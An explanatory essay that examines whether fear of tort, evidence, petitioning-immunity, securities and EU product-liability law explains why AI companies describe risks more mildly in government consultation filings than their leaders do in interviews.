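# Legal liability and disclosure exposure as an explanation for muted risk claims in AI companies' government filings

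## The gap between interviews and filings, and the legal explanation for it

Companies that build advanced AI often write to governments that are deciding how to regulate it. Many of them describe the dangers of AI more mildly in these documents than their leaders do elsewhere. One proposed reason is that a written statement of danger could later help someone who sues the company.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released the statement on May 30 with its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories listed under the center's *Statement on AI Risk* also include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run two of OpenAI's main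 rivals.

Thirteen days later, on June 12, OpenAI answered a US agency's request for comment with its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023). The company wrote that future models might have capabilities dangerous enough to pose "significant risks to public safety", and that the risks grow with a model's abilities, particularly if a malicious person directs the model or if the model's aims do not match human values. OpenAI also supported a licensing requirement for the most capable models, which few industries request for themselves, but it did not mention extinction.

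"Softening" here means that a company makes weaker, narrower or fewer statements of danger in a filing than its leaders make elsewhere at about the same time. The statements have to be from about the same time because leaders change their tone. According to a record kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Altman went from "lights out for all of us" in 2023 to a 2025 essay in which he expected the arrival of superhuman AI to feel "impressive but manageable". The comparison also has to be with the company's own leaders, because not all of them are alarmed. Yann LeCun, as chief AI scientist at Meta, called worries about existential risk "complete B.S.", so a Meta filing that leaves extinction out may match what its leaders think. At OpenAI the alarm had not faded by September 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs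 seems absurd given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### What a consultation filing is

A consultation filing is a company's written answer to a government's public request for comment or information. Agencies issue these requests while preparing a report, rule or national strategy, and anyone may reply.

In 2023 OpenAI responded to a request for comments from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on information policy. NTIA published the request on April 13 in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, and planned to use the replies in a report on AI accountability. Most of its 34 numbered questions were about audits, assessments, certificates and record-keeping. One was whether accountability measures can deal with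 "systemic and/or collective risks of harm", such as "emergent risks", so a company could have discussed catastrophic risks in its answer. The web page for NTIA's *Request for Comments* (2023) told commenters to respond to the questions and warned them that their submissions would be made public. NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 written comments.

The White House ran a larger exercise in 2025 to gather material for an AI Action Plan. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) made replies voluntary, capped them at 15 pages, and required each to include a statement that its author approved it "for public dissemination". Respondents could address any relevant AI policy topic, and the notice listed risks among its examples. The stated purpose was narrower, to sustain American "AI dominance" and keep burdensome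 requirements off private companies. The government later posted 10,068 responses on the *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information* page of NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research.

A company therefore drafts a filing knowing that reporters, competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers will be able to read it. They can also read or watch interviews, so publicity alone does not distinguish filings from interviews.

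### The law in outline

Most of the relevant law is tort law, under which an injured person can sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury and recover money. Its most general branch is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care to prevent harm to others. The duty to take such care does not depend on a contract. According to an article in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and AI developers already face considerable exposure to negligence claims. The plaintiff has to show that the company did not take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. What the company knew affects whether its care was reasonable, because a careful company takes more precautions against a danger it has recognized.

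Product liability covers harm from defective products. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a George Mason University slide deck, separates claims about design, manufacturing and warnings. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item, while a design defect affects the whole product line. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. Lawyers still dispute whether a chatbot is a "product", or a service or form of expression that these rules don't cover.

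A failure-to-warn claim alleges that a maker knew, or should have known, of a danger and did not tell users. The suit over the death of Zane Shamblin, a ChatGPT user who killed himself, includes one. According to the law firm McGuireWoods's (2025) summary of the complaint, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI gave inadequate warnings despite "actual and constructive knowledge" (what it knew and what it should have known) that ChatGPT's humanlike design encouraged people to substitute it for human support. Other chatbot suits also apply old tort doctrines to conversations with a machine, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on the University of Minnesota's law journals site. Failure-to-warn claims give a company's lawyers a reason to be wary of describing a danger to an agency, because the description shows that the company knows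 of the danger but may not count as a warning to the product's users, even if it appears on the agency's website.

Courts usually award compensation for the plaintiff's loss. They can add punitive damages for especially bad conduct, such as conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk. Knowledge matters most for punitive damages, because the same accident can cost a company far more if it knew of the risk beforehand.

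Securities law protects investors rather than injured people. A US company that sells shares may not mislead buyers about material facts, which are those a reasonable investor would consider important. Suppose a company tells an agency that its technology could cause mass death but tells shareholders that it faces only ordinary business risks. A shareholder's lawyer could use the first statement as evidence that the second was misleading. The company could remove the contradiction either by softening the agency filing or by being franker with investors, so securities law does not simply push companies toward silence.

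### The argument from liability

The liability explanation combines these rules into an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. A statement of danger in a consultation filing carries legal weight that the same remark in an interview lacks.
2. Such a statement therefore raises the legal costs that a company can expect.
3. Companies know this.
4. So they soften their filings.

Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School gives the fullest scholarly account of this mechanism in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ramakrishnan argues that a company that investigates and discloses its products' risks creates evidence that plaintiffs' lawyers can use. The evidence may help them prove that the product caused the injury. It also shows that the company knew of the risk, which can expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive not to investigate and disclose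 may be especially strong in AI, because regulators push makers of drugs, cars and chemicals to test and disclose, while AI developers have had no comparable regime.

Simple arithmetic supports the second premise. Let *p* be the chance of a lawsuit in which a jury sees the statement, *q* the amount by which the statement raises the chance of losing, *D* the compensation at stake and *R* the rise in expected punitive damages. The statement then adds about *p* × (*q* × *D* + *R*) to the company's expected costs. If *p* is 10 percent, *q* is 5 percentage points, *D* is $20 million and *R* is $10 million, the added cost is $1.1 million, of which $1 million comes from punitive damages. One such suit would matter little to a large AI company, but a sentence in a public filing is available to every later plaintiff, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can give rise to many plaintiffs.

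Candor also has legal benefits. Ramakrishnan notes that a company can cite its own testing and disclosure as proof of reasonable care. OpenAI did this in its answer to a lawsuit from the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, citing its testing and its published safety scorecard. Ramakrishnan also attributes much of the reluctance to disclose to ordinary market pressure, such as fear for a firm's reputation, which the prospect of lawsuits strengthens. He is writing about the testing and disclosure of risks in general, so applying his point to consultation filings requires a further inference.

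The first premise, that a filing is legally riskier than an interview, is the most open to doubt. A chief executive who talks about extinction on television also speaks for the company, and to a far larger audience. The rules of evidence determine whether a court would treat the two statements differently, and US law gives some protection to people who petition the government. If a filing is no riskier than an interview, fear of liability could still make a company cautious in general, but it would not explain a gap between the two.

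Everyday practice gives the third premise at least some support. Companies train engineers to be careful what they write in email, because during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, a careless message can prove that the company knew of a defect. *The 6D effect*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as a perverse result of making liability depend on provable knowledge. Filings differ from internal email, though, because a company has weeks to decide what goes into a filing, while an engineer writes email quickly and without a lawyer.

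### Rival explanations

Four other factors could produce the same gap. First, companies may tailor filings to the government in office. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* reported that when critics attacked OpenAI's March 2025 filing, an employee who posts as Roon replied that his colleagues were "crafting their communication to the audience". Second, different people may be speaking, since policy staff write filings while founders and scientists give the interviews. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, introduced the company's March filing. Third, agencies may ask narrow questions about audits or energy supply and get narrow answers. Fourth, companies lobbying for lighter rules have little reason to dwell on the dangers that would justify heavier ones. Consistent with this motive, Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* found that the 2025 submissions listed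 laws and liabilities that companies did not want.

Lobbying and liability are hard to separate as explanations for muted risk claims. Transformer reported that OpenAI's March 2025 filing asked for "liability protections", including protection from state rules on frontier models, in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. A company that makes such a request wants both less legal exposure and lighter regulation, and a vivid account of catastrophe would not help it get either.

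### Five predictions

If fear of liability does much of the work, it should leave traces that the rivals would not.

1. *Companies mute danger in legally exposed documents of every kind.* The legal cost attaches to the record, whoever its first reader was, so court papers, investor documents and product literature should be guarded too. Investor documents are the hardest case, because securities law can punish a company for leaving a risk out. Court papers have a complication of their own. In 2026 OpenAI asked a court to exclude testimony from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside Altman, and called his views "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a doomer in court*. But a party to a lawsuit has reason to belittle an unwelcome expert whatever it fears from its own past statements.

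2. *Companies mute statements about current products more than remarks about distant futures.* Someone whom a chatbot has already harmed can sue now. Extinction would leave nobody to sue, and even a lesser catastrophe could bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company worth less than a trillion dollars, which under strict liability loses the same amount, everything it has, whether it causes one trillion dollars of damage or five. On this logic the word missing from OpenAI's June 2023 filing was among the cheaper ones to include. A defender of the liability explanation can answer that a jury in an ordinary injury case might judge a company more harshly after hearing that its chief executive feared extinction. There is also a reading of the same pattern that needs no lawyers: Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*,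 argues that AI companies talk up potential future risks as a defense against regulation and unfavorable evidence.

3. *Wording changes when legal exposure changes.* Dates help here. Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025 and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI the same day. The Raine family sued OpenAI on August 26. The March 2025 filings fall between the two events. Softening that set in by March fits tailoring to a new government more easily, while softening that began after August would point toward liability, unless the companies had seen the lawsuits coming. A law that shielded developers from suits would make a cleaner test, because companies could then speak more freely at no legal cost.

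4. *Companies with more exposure mute more.* Exposure rises with the number of users and with the assets that a court could reach. A fair test compares each company's filings with its own leaders' words, since a raw count of alarming sentences would mostly measure who is alarmed. Google shows the difficulty. The Future of Life Institute found that the leaders of Google DeepMind regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews while those of its parent company do not, so the size of Google's gap depends on whose interviews one picks.

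5. *Plaintiffs make more use of filings than of interviews.* This bears directly on the first premise. If lawyers quote podcasts and blog posts as readily as they quote submissions to agencies, filings have no special legal weight in practice. A simple count could mislead, however, because a company that has softened its filings successfully leaves plaintiffs little in them to quote. The more telling cases are filings in which a company did describe a danger, as OpenAI did in June 2023.

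## How a statement about danger can be used in an injury lawsuit

The first premise is that a filing is legally riskier than an interview. To test it, suppose a chief executive tells a podcast host that AI could help someone build a weapon, and a week later the company's policy team writes the same thing to an agency. Someone is then injured and sues. The plaintiff's lawyer has to persuade the judge to let the jury hear the statement, then use it to prove part of the claim.

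### Hearsay and a company's own words

*Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)* of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines hearsay as a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers to prove that what the statement asserts is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay, partly because the jury cannot watch the speaker face cross-examination. Rule 801(d)(2) makes an exception for an opposing party's statement, which is something one side said earlier that the other side now wants to use against it. The concern about cross-examination carries little weight when the statement is a company's own, because the company would be cross-examining itself.

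The rule lists whose statements count as the company's own. The list includes anyone the company authorized to speak on the subject, and any employee who spoke about a matter within the scope of the job while still employed. A person who signs a filing for the company is in the first group, and a chief executive giving an interview is in the second and usually the first.

In many older cases, courts required proof that an employee was authorized to speak for an employer before the employee's statement could be used against it. *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions*, a chapter from an evidence-law text, gives the example of a truck driver who hits a car and says that he should not have been drinking. Under the older approach, his words could not be used against the trucking company because it had never authorized him to speak for it. The federal rule allows them. By the same logic, a safety researcher's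 remarks about the tests she runs can be used against her employer, though the rule does not cover what she says after resigning.

A statement can be used against the company that made it even if it doesn't admit fault. In 2011 the committee responsible for the federal rules of evidence replaced "admissions" with "statements" in the heading of the rule that covers such evidence. *§ 32.05 Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents* recounts that the committee found the old word confusing, because a statement can qualify even if it was not against the speaker's interest when made. A company therefore cannot keep a statement about danger out of court by presenting its concern as proof that it acts responsibly.

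The lawyer can also avoid the hearsay rule altogether. The statement is not hearsay if she offers it to show that the company was aware of a possible danger, and not that the danger was real. This applies equally to statements made on a podcast and in a filing.

### Who speaks for a company in California

Many lawsuits against AI companies are in California. Federal courts there apply the federal rules of evidence, but state courts apply California's own. The California Legislature's *Evidence Code section 1222* (1965) allows a statement to be used as evidence against a company if the company authorized the speaker to make statements for it on that subject. Read literally, this rule would exclude the truck driver's statement.

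California judges read the rule less literally. In *Bowser v. Ford Motor Company* (2022), a case about a defective truck engine, the California Court of Appeal concluded that the state's supreme court had brought the rule close to the broader federal one. A senior title can be enough to establish authority, but for lower-ranking employees the plaintiff needs evidence of what their job involved. Emails from the director of Ford's North American diesel program qualified because his job was to sort out the engine's problems. A purchasing manager's email saying the engine's launch was "not going well" did not qualify on this ground, because the evidence showed only his title.

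Two earlier decisions show that a speaker's rank and setting can affect whether a statement counts as the company's. Sills (1997), in *O'Mary v. Mitsubishi Electronics America, Inc*, had no doubt that a company president's words did. He did not think a vice-president's title was enough, but he accepted a vice-president's account of company policy because the man had given it to his own managers, in a company conference room, on company time. In *O'Neill v. Novartis Consumer Health, Inc*, Epstein (2007) considered meeting minutes signed by a drug maker's director of regulatory affairs, which described the safety of a decongestant as being in "Regulatory limbo". Two women who had suffered strokes wanted the jury to see the minutes. Epstein upheld the trial judge's refusal because the women had offered no proof of the director's authority beyond his title.

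A director of regulatory affairs is the closest match in these cases to the policy staff who write consultation filings, but the minutes were internal. When a company submits comments in its own name, it has authorized their author to speak on the subject, so the author's rank no longer matters. California's rule therefore makes a filing easier to use than a policy analyst's remark at a conference, but no easier to use than an interview with the chief executive. The liability explanation depends on the second comparison.

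### The judge's power to exclude

A judge may keep even an otherwise admissible statement from the jury. Federal Rule of Evidence 403 allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Section 352 of California's Evidence Code gives state judges a similar power.

Evidence is not unfair merely because it damages one side's case. In the Mitsubishi case, an age-discrimination suit, the vice-president had reported that one of the firm's founders wanted to replace managers over 40 with younger ones. The trial judge excluded this report as "very, very prejudicial". Sills held that this was an abuse of discretion, since the most informative evidence is often the most damaging.

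The timing of a statement affects its value as evidence. In the decongestant case, the plaintiffs wanted to use testimony that Novartis's experts had given in another lawsuit. The trial judge excluded it, and Epstein agreed, partly because the experts had testified after the two women's strokes, so their testimony revealed little about what the company had known beforehand. A public filing cannot prove what a company knew before writing it, but it can help to prove knowledge in a suit over any later injury.

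### What knowledge proves

Once the jury has heard the statement, how much it helps the plaintiff depends on the type of legal claim. In negligence, the plaintiff has to show that the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable company would have recognized the risk of that general kind of injury. A company that described the risk in writing will struggle to call it unforeseeable. The statement can also help prove causation when a criminal directly caused the injury. Defendants often argue that a stranger's crime breaks the chain of causation between their carelessness and the injury, but that argument is weaker if they had predicted the crime.

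Next comes breach, the failure to take reasonable care. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, recall a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs sailed without one, but the court still found the owner at fault, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that its absence put at risk. The judge, Learned Hand, turned this kind of comparison into a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose. A defendant is careless if

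*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Where a precaution only reduces the probability, *P* stands for the reduction.

Suppose a filter against questions about poisons would cost a chatbot company $2 million a year and halve the chance of a poisoning that causes $50 million of harm. If a reasonable developer would put the yearly chance at 1 percent, the filter prevents 0.5 percent × $50 million, or $250,000, of expected harm. That is less than the filter costs, so leaving it out is not careless. Now suppose the company had tested the model and recorded that it helped novices. If the jury concludes that a developer with those results should have put the chance at 10 percent, the filter prevents 5 percent × $50 million, or $2.5 million, and leaving it out is a breach. The only difference is that the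 plaintiff has shown the company had reason to expect more harm, since the filter costs the same and the chatbot is no more dangerous.

Juries seldom do this multiplication, because judges usually instruct them to ask what a reasonably careful company would have done. But the example shows that the statements relevant to breach are those that help a jury judge how likely a particular harm was and which precaution would have reduced it.

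According to Epstein, a California drug maker is strictly liable for failing to warn of dangers that were "known or knowable" in light of the best scientific knowledge available at the time. A company's own statement about a danger proves that it was known, but published research can prove that it was knowable even if the company said nothing. Keeping a filing vague therefore protects the company less than one might expect.

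The decongestant litigation also shows that a regulatory record can help a defendant. The trial judge told the jury that it could consider what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did or did not do when deciding whether the product was safe and whether its risk was knowable. The FDA had left the ingredient on sale for years while it looked into safety concerns, and Novartis won. An AI company that had told the government about a danger could make a similar but weaker argument, because an agency that collects comments on AI policy may have no power over any product, whereas the FDA could have asked for the drug's withdrawal much earlier.

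California's Civil Code section 3294 requires "clear and convincing" evidence of malice, oppression or fraud for punitive damages, a higher standard than the one for compensation. Malice includes despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. When the defendant is a corporation, the plaintiff must also tie that state of mind to an officer, a director or a managing agent. The state's supreme court has defined a managing agent as someone with real independent authority over corporate policy.

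This last requirement can determine whether an award of punitive damages stands. In an appeal published by the California Courts, a man with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, had won punitive damages from the company that supplied the talc in Old Spice powder. The supplier accepted that it had been negligent and disputed only whether any officer, director or managing agent had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. The court found insufficient evidence that any of them had, and reversed the award.

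An executive's interview can therefore expose a company to more liability than a policy team's filing. The filing shows that the company knew of a danger, but a plaintiff who wants punitive damages must also show that someone near the top knew of it and disregarded it. The chief executive's own words are direct evidence of that knowledge. Punitive damages made up most of the cost in the earlier arithmetic, so a company worried about liability should care most about this part of the law. The difference between the interview and the filing disappears if an officer signs the filing or the plaintiff can prove that an officer approved it.

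### Three sentences in one lawsuit

How much this matters depends on what the company wrote. Suppose a man uses a company's chatbot to make a biological toxin in 2027 and poisons a bystander, who sues the company. A year earlier, the company had filed comments containing one of three sentences.

| Step | "AI could end humanity" | "Future models may aid bioweapons" | "Our current model gives concerning help" |
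|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | No obstacle | No obstacle | No obstacle |
| Judge's weighing | Good grounds for exclusion | Probably comes in | Almost certainly comes in |
| Foreseeability | Wrong kind of harm | Right kind of harm, no particular product | Right kind of harm, right product |
| Breach | Says nothing useful about probability | A reason to test each new model | A reason to add safeguards now |
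| Failure to warn | Too vague for any user to act on | Describes no product yet on sale | Known danger, but a warning would not deter a poisoner |
| Punitive damages | Little by itself | Some, if executives released a later model without testing it | Most, if an executive knew and did nothing |

The sentence about humanity helps the plaintiff least, although it sounds the worst. American courts generally limit liability to harms that result from the risk that made the conduct careless. A company could be reckless about extinction without being liable to this bystander for it, because she was hurt by a poisoner and not by an AI that escaped human control. The company's lawyers would also ask the judge to exclude the sentence because it could inflame a jury, but they might fail if the plaintiff offered it to show the company's general attitude to safety.

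A warning about future models becomes more useful to a plaintiff over time. When the company files it, the models it describes are not yet on sale. If the company later releases a more capable model and a poisoner uses it, the plaintiff can argue that the company predicted this misuse and should have tested for it before the release. OpenAI's June 2023 filing contained such warnings about malicious users directing future models.

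Only the sentence about the current model connects the company's knowledge with the product, the type of injury and the date. It supports a higher *P* in the Hand formula and points to a precaution that the company could have taken. The sentence hurts the company most if the company then did nothing about the danger, but it can help the defense if the filing also describes safeguards that the company actually added.

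A lawyer reviewing a draft filing would therefore have the strongest reason to cut specific statements about products already on sale, and a fairly weak reason to cut statements about extinction. Yet AI companies publish such specific statements in the safety reports that accompany new models. Transparency laws now require some of this reporting, but companies were doing it before those laws existed, and fear of creating evidence did not stop them.

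### What sets a filing apart

One legal difference between filings and interviews is that the federal false-statements statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, can apply to a government filing but not to exaggeration on a podcast. The statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, even if the statement is not under oath. The penalty is up to five years in prison.

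The statute punishes lying, whether a company understates a danger or exaggerates it. A company that wrote "we know of no serious risk" after its own tests had found one would be in more trouble than a company that described the risk. Silence is usually safer. The statute does cover concealing a material fact, but the federal appeals court in Washington has held that this requires a legal duty to disclose, and an agency that invites voluntary comments does not normally create one. A cautious lawyer might also delete a forecast the company cannot support, such as a percentage chance of catastrophe, although a sincere opinion about the future is very hard to prosecute as a lie. The statute could therefore lead companies to soften some claims to match what they can document, but they would be doing so for accuracy, not to guard against injury lawsuits.

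A filing in the company's name is also harder to explain away than an interview, which a chief executive can say reflected a personal view or used "AI" to mean the whole industry. Several people have usually reviewed the filing's wording, so a jury may find it more persuasive as the company's considered position. This gives a plaintiff only a modest advantage, because the rules of evidence allow the interview as evidence anyway.

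The remaining difference is that petitioning immunity, which US lawyers call the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, can protect filings. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), small coal operators complained that a union and large mining companies had jointly lobbied the government to drive them out of the market. The U.S. Supreme Court held that joint efforts to influence public officials do not violate antitrust law, even when intended to eliminate competition. Courts later extended the protection to petitions to administrative agencies and to claims outside antitrust, including some product liability claims.

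Noerr-Pennington immunity prevents a plaintiff from winning damages for a company's petition to the government, but the jury may still hear about the petition. In a footnote to *Pennington*, the Supreme Court wrote that a trial judge could admit evidence of lobbying to show the "purpose and character" of other conduct, if the evidence was informative and not unduly prejudicial. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit (1981) read the footnote the same way, but required the judge to instruct the jury properly.

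Sarokin (1987), in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc*, applied that distinction to cigarette makers accused of giving Congress false information. He called such conduct, if it had happened, "unethical and reprehensible", but held that the First Amendment protected it as political speech, so the plaintiff could not recover damages for it. He did not rule out its use as evidence of a wider pattern of deception, and left that decision for trial. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Antitrust and Corruption*, by contrast, argues that the First Amendment creates no right to deceive agencies or file false statements, and that courts should abandon the immunity altogether.

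A more recent decision is closer to an AI company's situation. Judge David Faber (2021), in *City of Huntington, West Virginia et al v. AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation*, heard claims that drug distributors had contributed to the opioid epidemic. The distributors wanted to exclude evidence of lobbying, court briefs and a publicity campaign by their trade association. The plaintiffs replied that the distributors denied knowing their legal duties, and that people who try to change a rule must know what it requires. Faber admitted the evidence, agreeing that it was relevant to what the distributors knew. He relied on a ruling about General Motors' defective ignition switches, in which another judge had decided that careful jury instructions were the right remedy for any misuse of lobbying evidence.

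The same reasoning could apply to AI filings. In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI asked for protection from liability, and a plaintiff might argue that a company does not ask for protection against lawsuits it cannot foresee. That argument does not require the submission to mention any danger. If OpenAI's lawyers had been worried mainly about creating evidence, the request itself should have troubled them.

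Defense lawyers see more protection in the doctrine. ArentFox Schiff's *How Manufacturers Can Protect Their Lobbying Efforts With the Noerr-Pennington Doctrine* cites courts that dismissed claims against manufacturers on this ground, and a Philadelphia tobacco case in which the doctrine kept lobbying evidence out. One of the firm's main examples is *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek*, a 1996 suit against gun makers. The judge ruled for the manufacturers in part because their lobbying was lawful but, as Faber noted, also accepted that the lobbying might have some value as evidence. Prost, Anderson and colleagues, in *The Mounting Attacks on Company Sponsored Science, Speech, and Experts*, complain that plaintiffs in product cases use companies' lawful petitioning to support their claims. If they are right, companies have some reason to be careful about what they file.

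It is less certain how much such evidence harms the defendant. Lewyn (1989), in *The Admissibility of Evidence Protected by Noerr-Pennington*, found that judges in antitrust cases are most likely to admit evidence of petitioning the government when it is superfluous. If injury cases follow the same pattern, juries tend to see a filing when the plaintiff already has better proof.

Petitioning immunity therefore works against the first premise, because it gives a company at least as much legal protection for a filing as for an interview, and often more. The immunity does lower the legal risk of understating a danger in a filing, since an injured person cannot easily win damages on that ground. This helps explain why companies can safely write mild filings, but not why they would fear writing frank ones.

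### Silence as evidence

Employees still write about dangers that their company leaves out of its filings. In discovery, the plaintiff can demand internal test results, chat messages and earlier drafts of the filing. Attorney-client privilege may protect a lawyer's advice about a draft, but it does not protect the underlying facts. A jury that sees a test report describing a danger and a public document omitting it may conclude that the company hid what it knew.

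In the truck-engine case, the California Court of Appeal ruled that emails were admissible, including one in which the sender told colleagues that the engine had exceeded Ford's own pressure limits and that they should not publish this. The jury found that Ford had committed fraud by both misrepresentation and concealment. It awarded $253,861 in punitive damages, six times the $42,310 in compensation, and the appeals court upheld the award.

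A plaintiff who claims concealment has to show that the company had a duty to disclose and that she would have acted differently had she known. In California, that duty can arise when a seller alone knows an important fact or tells only half of the truth about it. A mild answer to an agency does not establish either point by itself, because few chatbot users read agency dockets. The duty to warn is owed to users, so a company could say little to the government and still satisfy it with a clear warning in the product, but staying quiet everywhere would be legally risky.

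Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough safety documentation lowers a responsible developer's legal exposure. They rely partly on nuclear security research in which judges, attorneys and insurers indicated that good records of governance can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. The comparison is loose because nuclear operators work under detailed regulation and a statutory cap on liability, and AI developers have neither. The argument also concerns records of risks that a company manages, so it applies less well to a company that would have to describe a danger it has not dealt with.

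A rational company would therefore disclose the dangers it had addressed and stay quiet about known problems it had no fix for.

### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products marketed from December 9, 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, whether installed or used over the internet, so European claimants will not face the American dispute over whether a chatbot is a product. It exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied as part of a business.

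Under the EU's product liability directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, which can include medically recognized psychological harm. She does not have to prove that the company was careless or knew of the danger, and the directive provides for compensation but not punitive damages. A company's statement about danger is therefore less useful to a European claimant than to a Californian one.

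A company's statement about a danger can still help a plaintiff. A company can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless a member state has removed this defense. The test is the general state of knowledge, not what the company believed, but a developer that had described the problem to a government would find the defense hard to use.

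The directive's rules on evidence make silence less useful to companies. In many European countries, claimants have had nothing like American discovery. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove.

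The EU had planned a companion law on fault-based claims over AI, but Kierans and colleagues note that it abandoned the proposal in early 2025. The remaining directive rewards companies for making safer products and gives them little reason to tone down a filing. It is also unlikely to have influenced the earliest filings, because OpenAI answered the American agency in June 2023, sixteen months before the EU adopted the directive.

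## How securities and AI transparency laws punish misleading risk statements

Injury law gives companies reasons to avoid describing dangers they have not fixed, while securities law mostly punishes them for making a danger sound smaller to investors than they know it to be. Since 2025, several states have passed AI laws that apply a similar rule to what developers tell regulators and the public.

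### Misleading investors

The broadest securities rule is Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices share sales. It bans untrue statements of material fact "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security". It also bans half-truths, where a company's statement misleads because it leaves out a material fact. "Any security" includes shares in private companies, so the rule applied to AI developers while they were still raising money from selected investors.

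Judge Shalina Kumar's 2025 opinion in *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (FindLaw), a case about GM's robotaxi subsidiary, Cruise, lists what an investor has to show. The speaker must have made a material misstatement or misleading omission, either intending to deceive or acting recklessly, a state of mind lawyers call scienter. The misstatement or omission must be connected with a trade in the security, and the investor must have relied on it and lost money because of it.

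A company can be liable under securities law for statements that were not addressed to investors. In Kumar, the court held that statements to the press about a crash were connected with trading in GM shares, because widely read outlets carried them and analysts would have considered them when valuing GM. The same reasoning covers an interview, a blog post and, in principle, a consultation filing. Proving that an investor relied on the statement is a bigger obstacle. Courts usually presume that the price of a listed share reflects the company's public statements, so its buyers need not have read them, but buyers of private shares get no such presumption. An OpenAI investor who had not read the company's June 2023 comments to NTIA would struggle to bring a claim based on them.

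Materiality depends on how much a fact would change the total mix of information for a reasonable investor. The Supreme Court weighs the probability of an uncertain event against its magnitude. Suppose a company worth $500 billion privately believes that one of its models has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster big enough to bankrupt it. The expected loss to shareholders is 0.02 × $500 billion, or $10 billion, and most investors would want to know that. Human extinction would not raise the figure, because shareholders cannot lose more than their whole investment. But courts set no numerical cutoff, and a judge might consider either event too speculative to be material.

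Most claims about catastrophic risk are opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a pharmacy company that had told investors it believed its contracts were legal, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it did not hold the opinion, if the opinion contained a false fact, or if it misled investors by leaving out facts about the opinion's basis. A chief executive who sincerely puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent is therefore fairly safe. A company that tells investors "we believe this risk is remote" is less safe if its chief executive has been giving that 10 percent estimate in interviews, because the interviews suggest that the company did not believe what it told investors.

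Saying nothing carries even less legal risk. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), investors complained that an infrastructure company had not disclosed how a coming limit on sulfur in shipping fuel would hurt its storage business. The Supreme Court held unanimously that private investors cannot sue over pure silence under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misstatements, even if another SEC rule required the company to speak, though they can sue over half-truths. A consultation filing that never mentions extinction is silent on that risk. But if a filing assures the government that the company has its models under control when its own tests show otherwise, that is at least a half-truth.

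### Selling shares to the public

The rules become stricter when a company registers shares for sale to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers sue over a registration statement, such as an S-1, that contains a material misstatement or leaves out a material fact that SEC rules required. Buyers do not have to prove intent to deceive or, usually, that they relied on the statement. The company has almost no defense if the document was misleading, although it can reduce the damages by proving that something else made the shares fall. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

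These suits still fail if investors cannot identify a misleading statement. A federal judge in California dismissed one against the grocery-delivery company Instacart, its officers and directors, and its underwriters, according to A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of California Dismisses Putative Securities Class Action* (2025).

SEC rules require both an S-1 and a 10-K to include risk factors, which describe what makes the investment risky. A company that leaves a material risk out of its S-1 can face a Section 11 claim for the omission alone. *Macquarie* rules out such claims under Rule 10b-5. This disclosure duty applied to Anthropic's S-1 for its first public offering in November 2026, but it does not apply to consultation filings.

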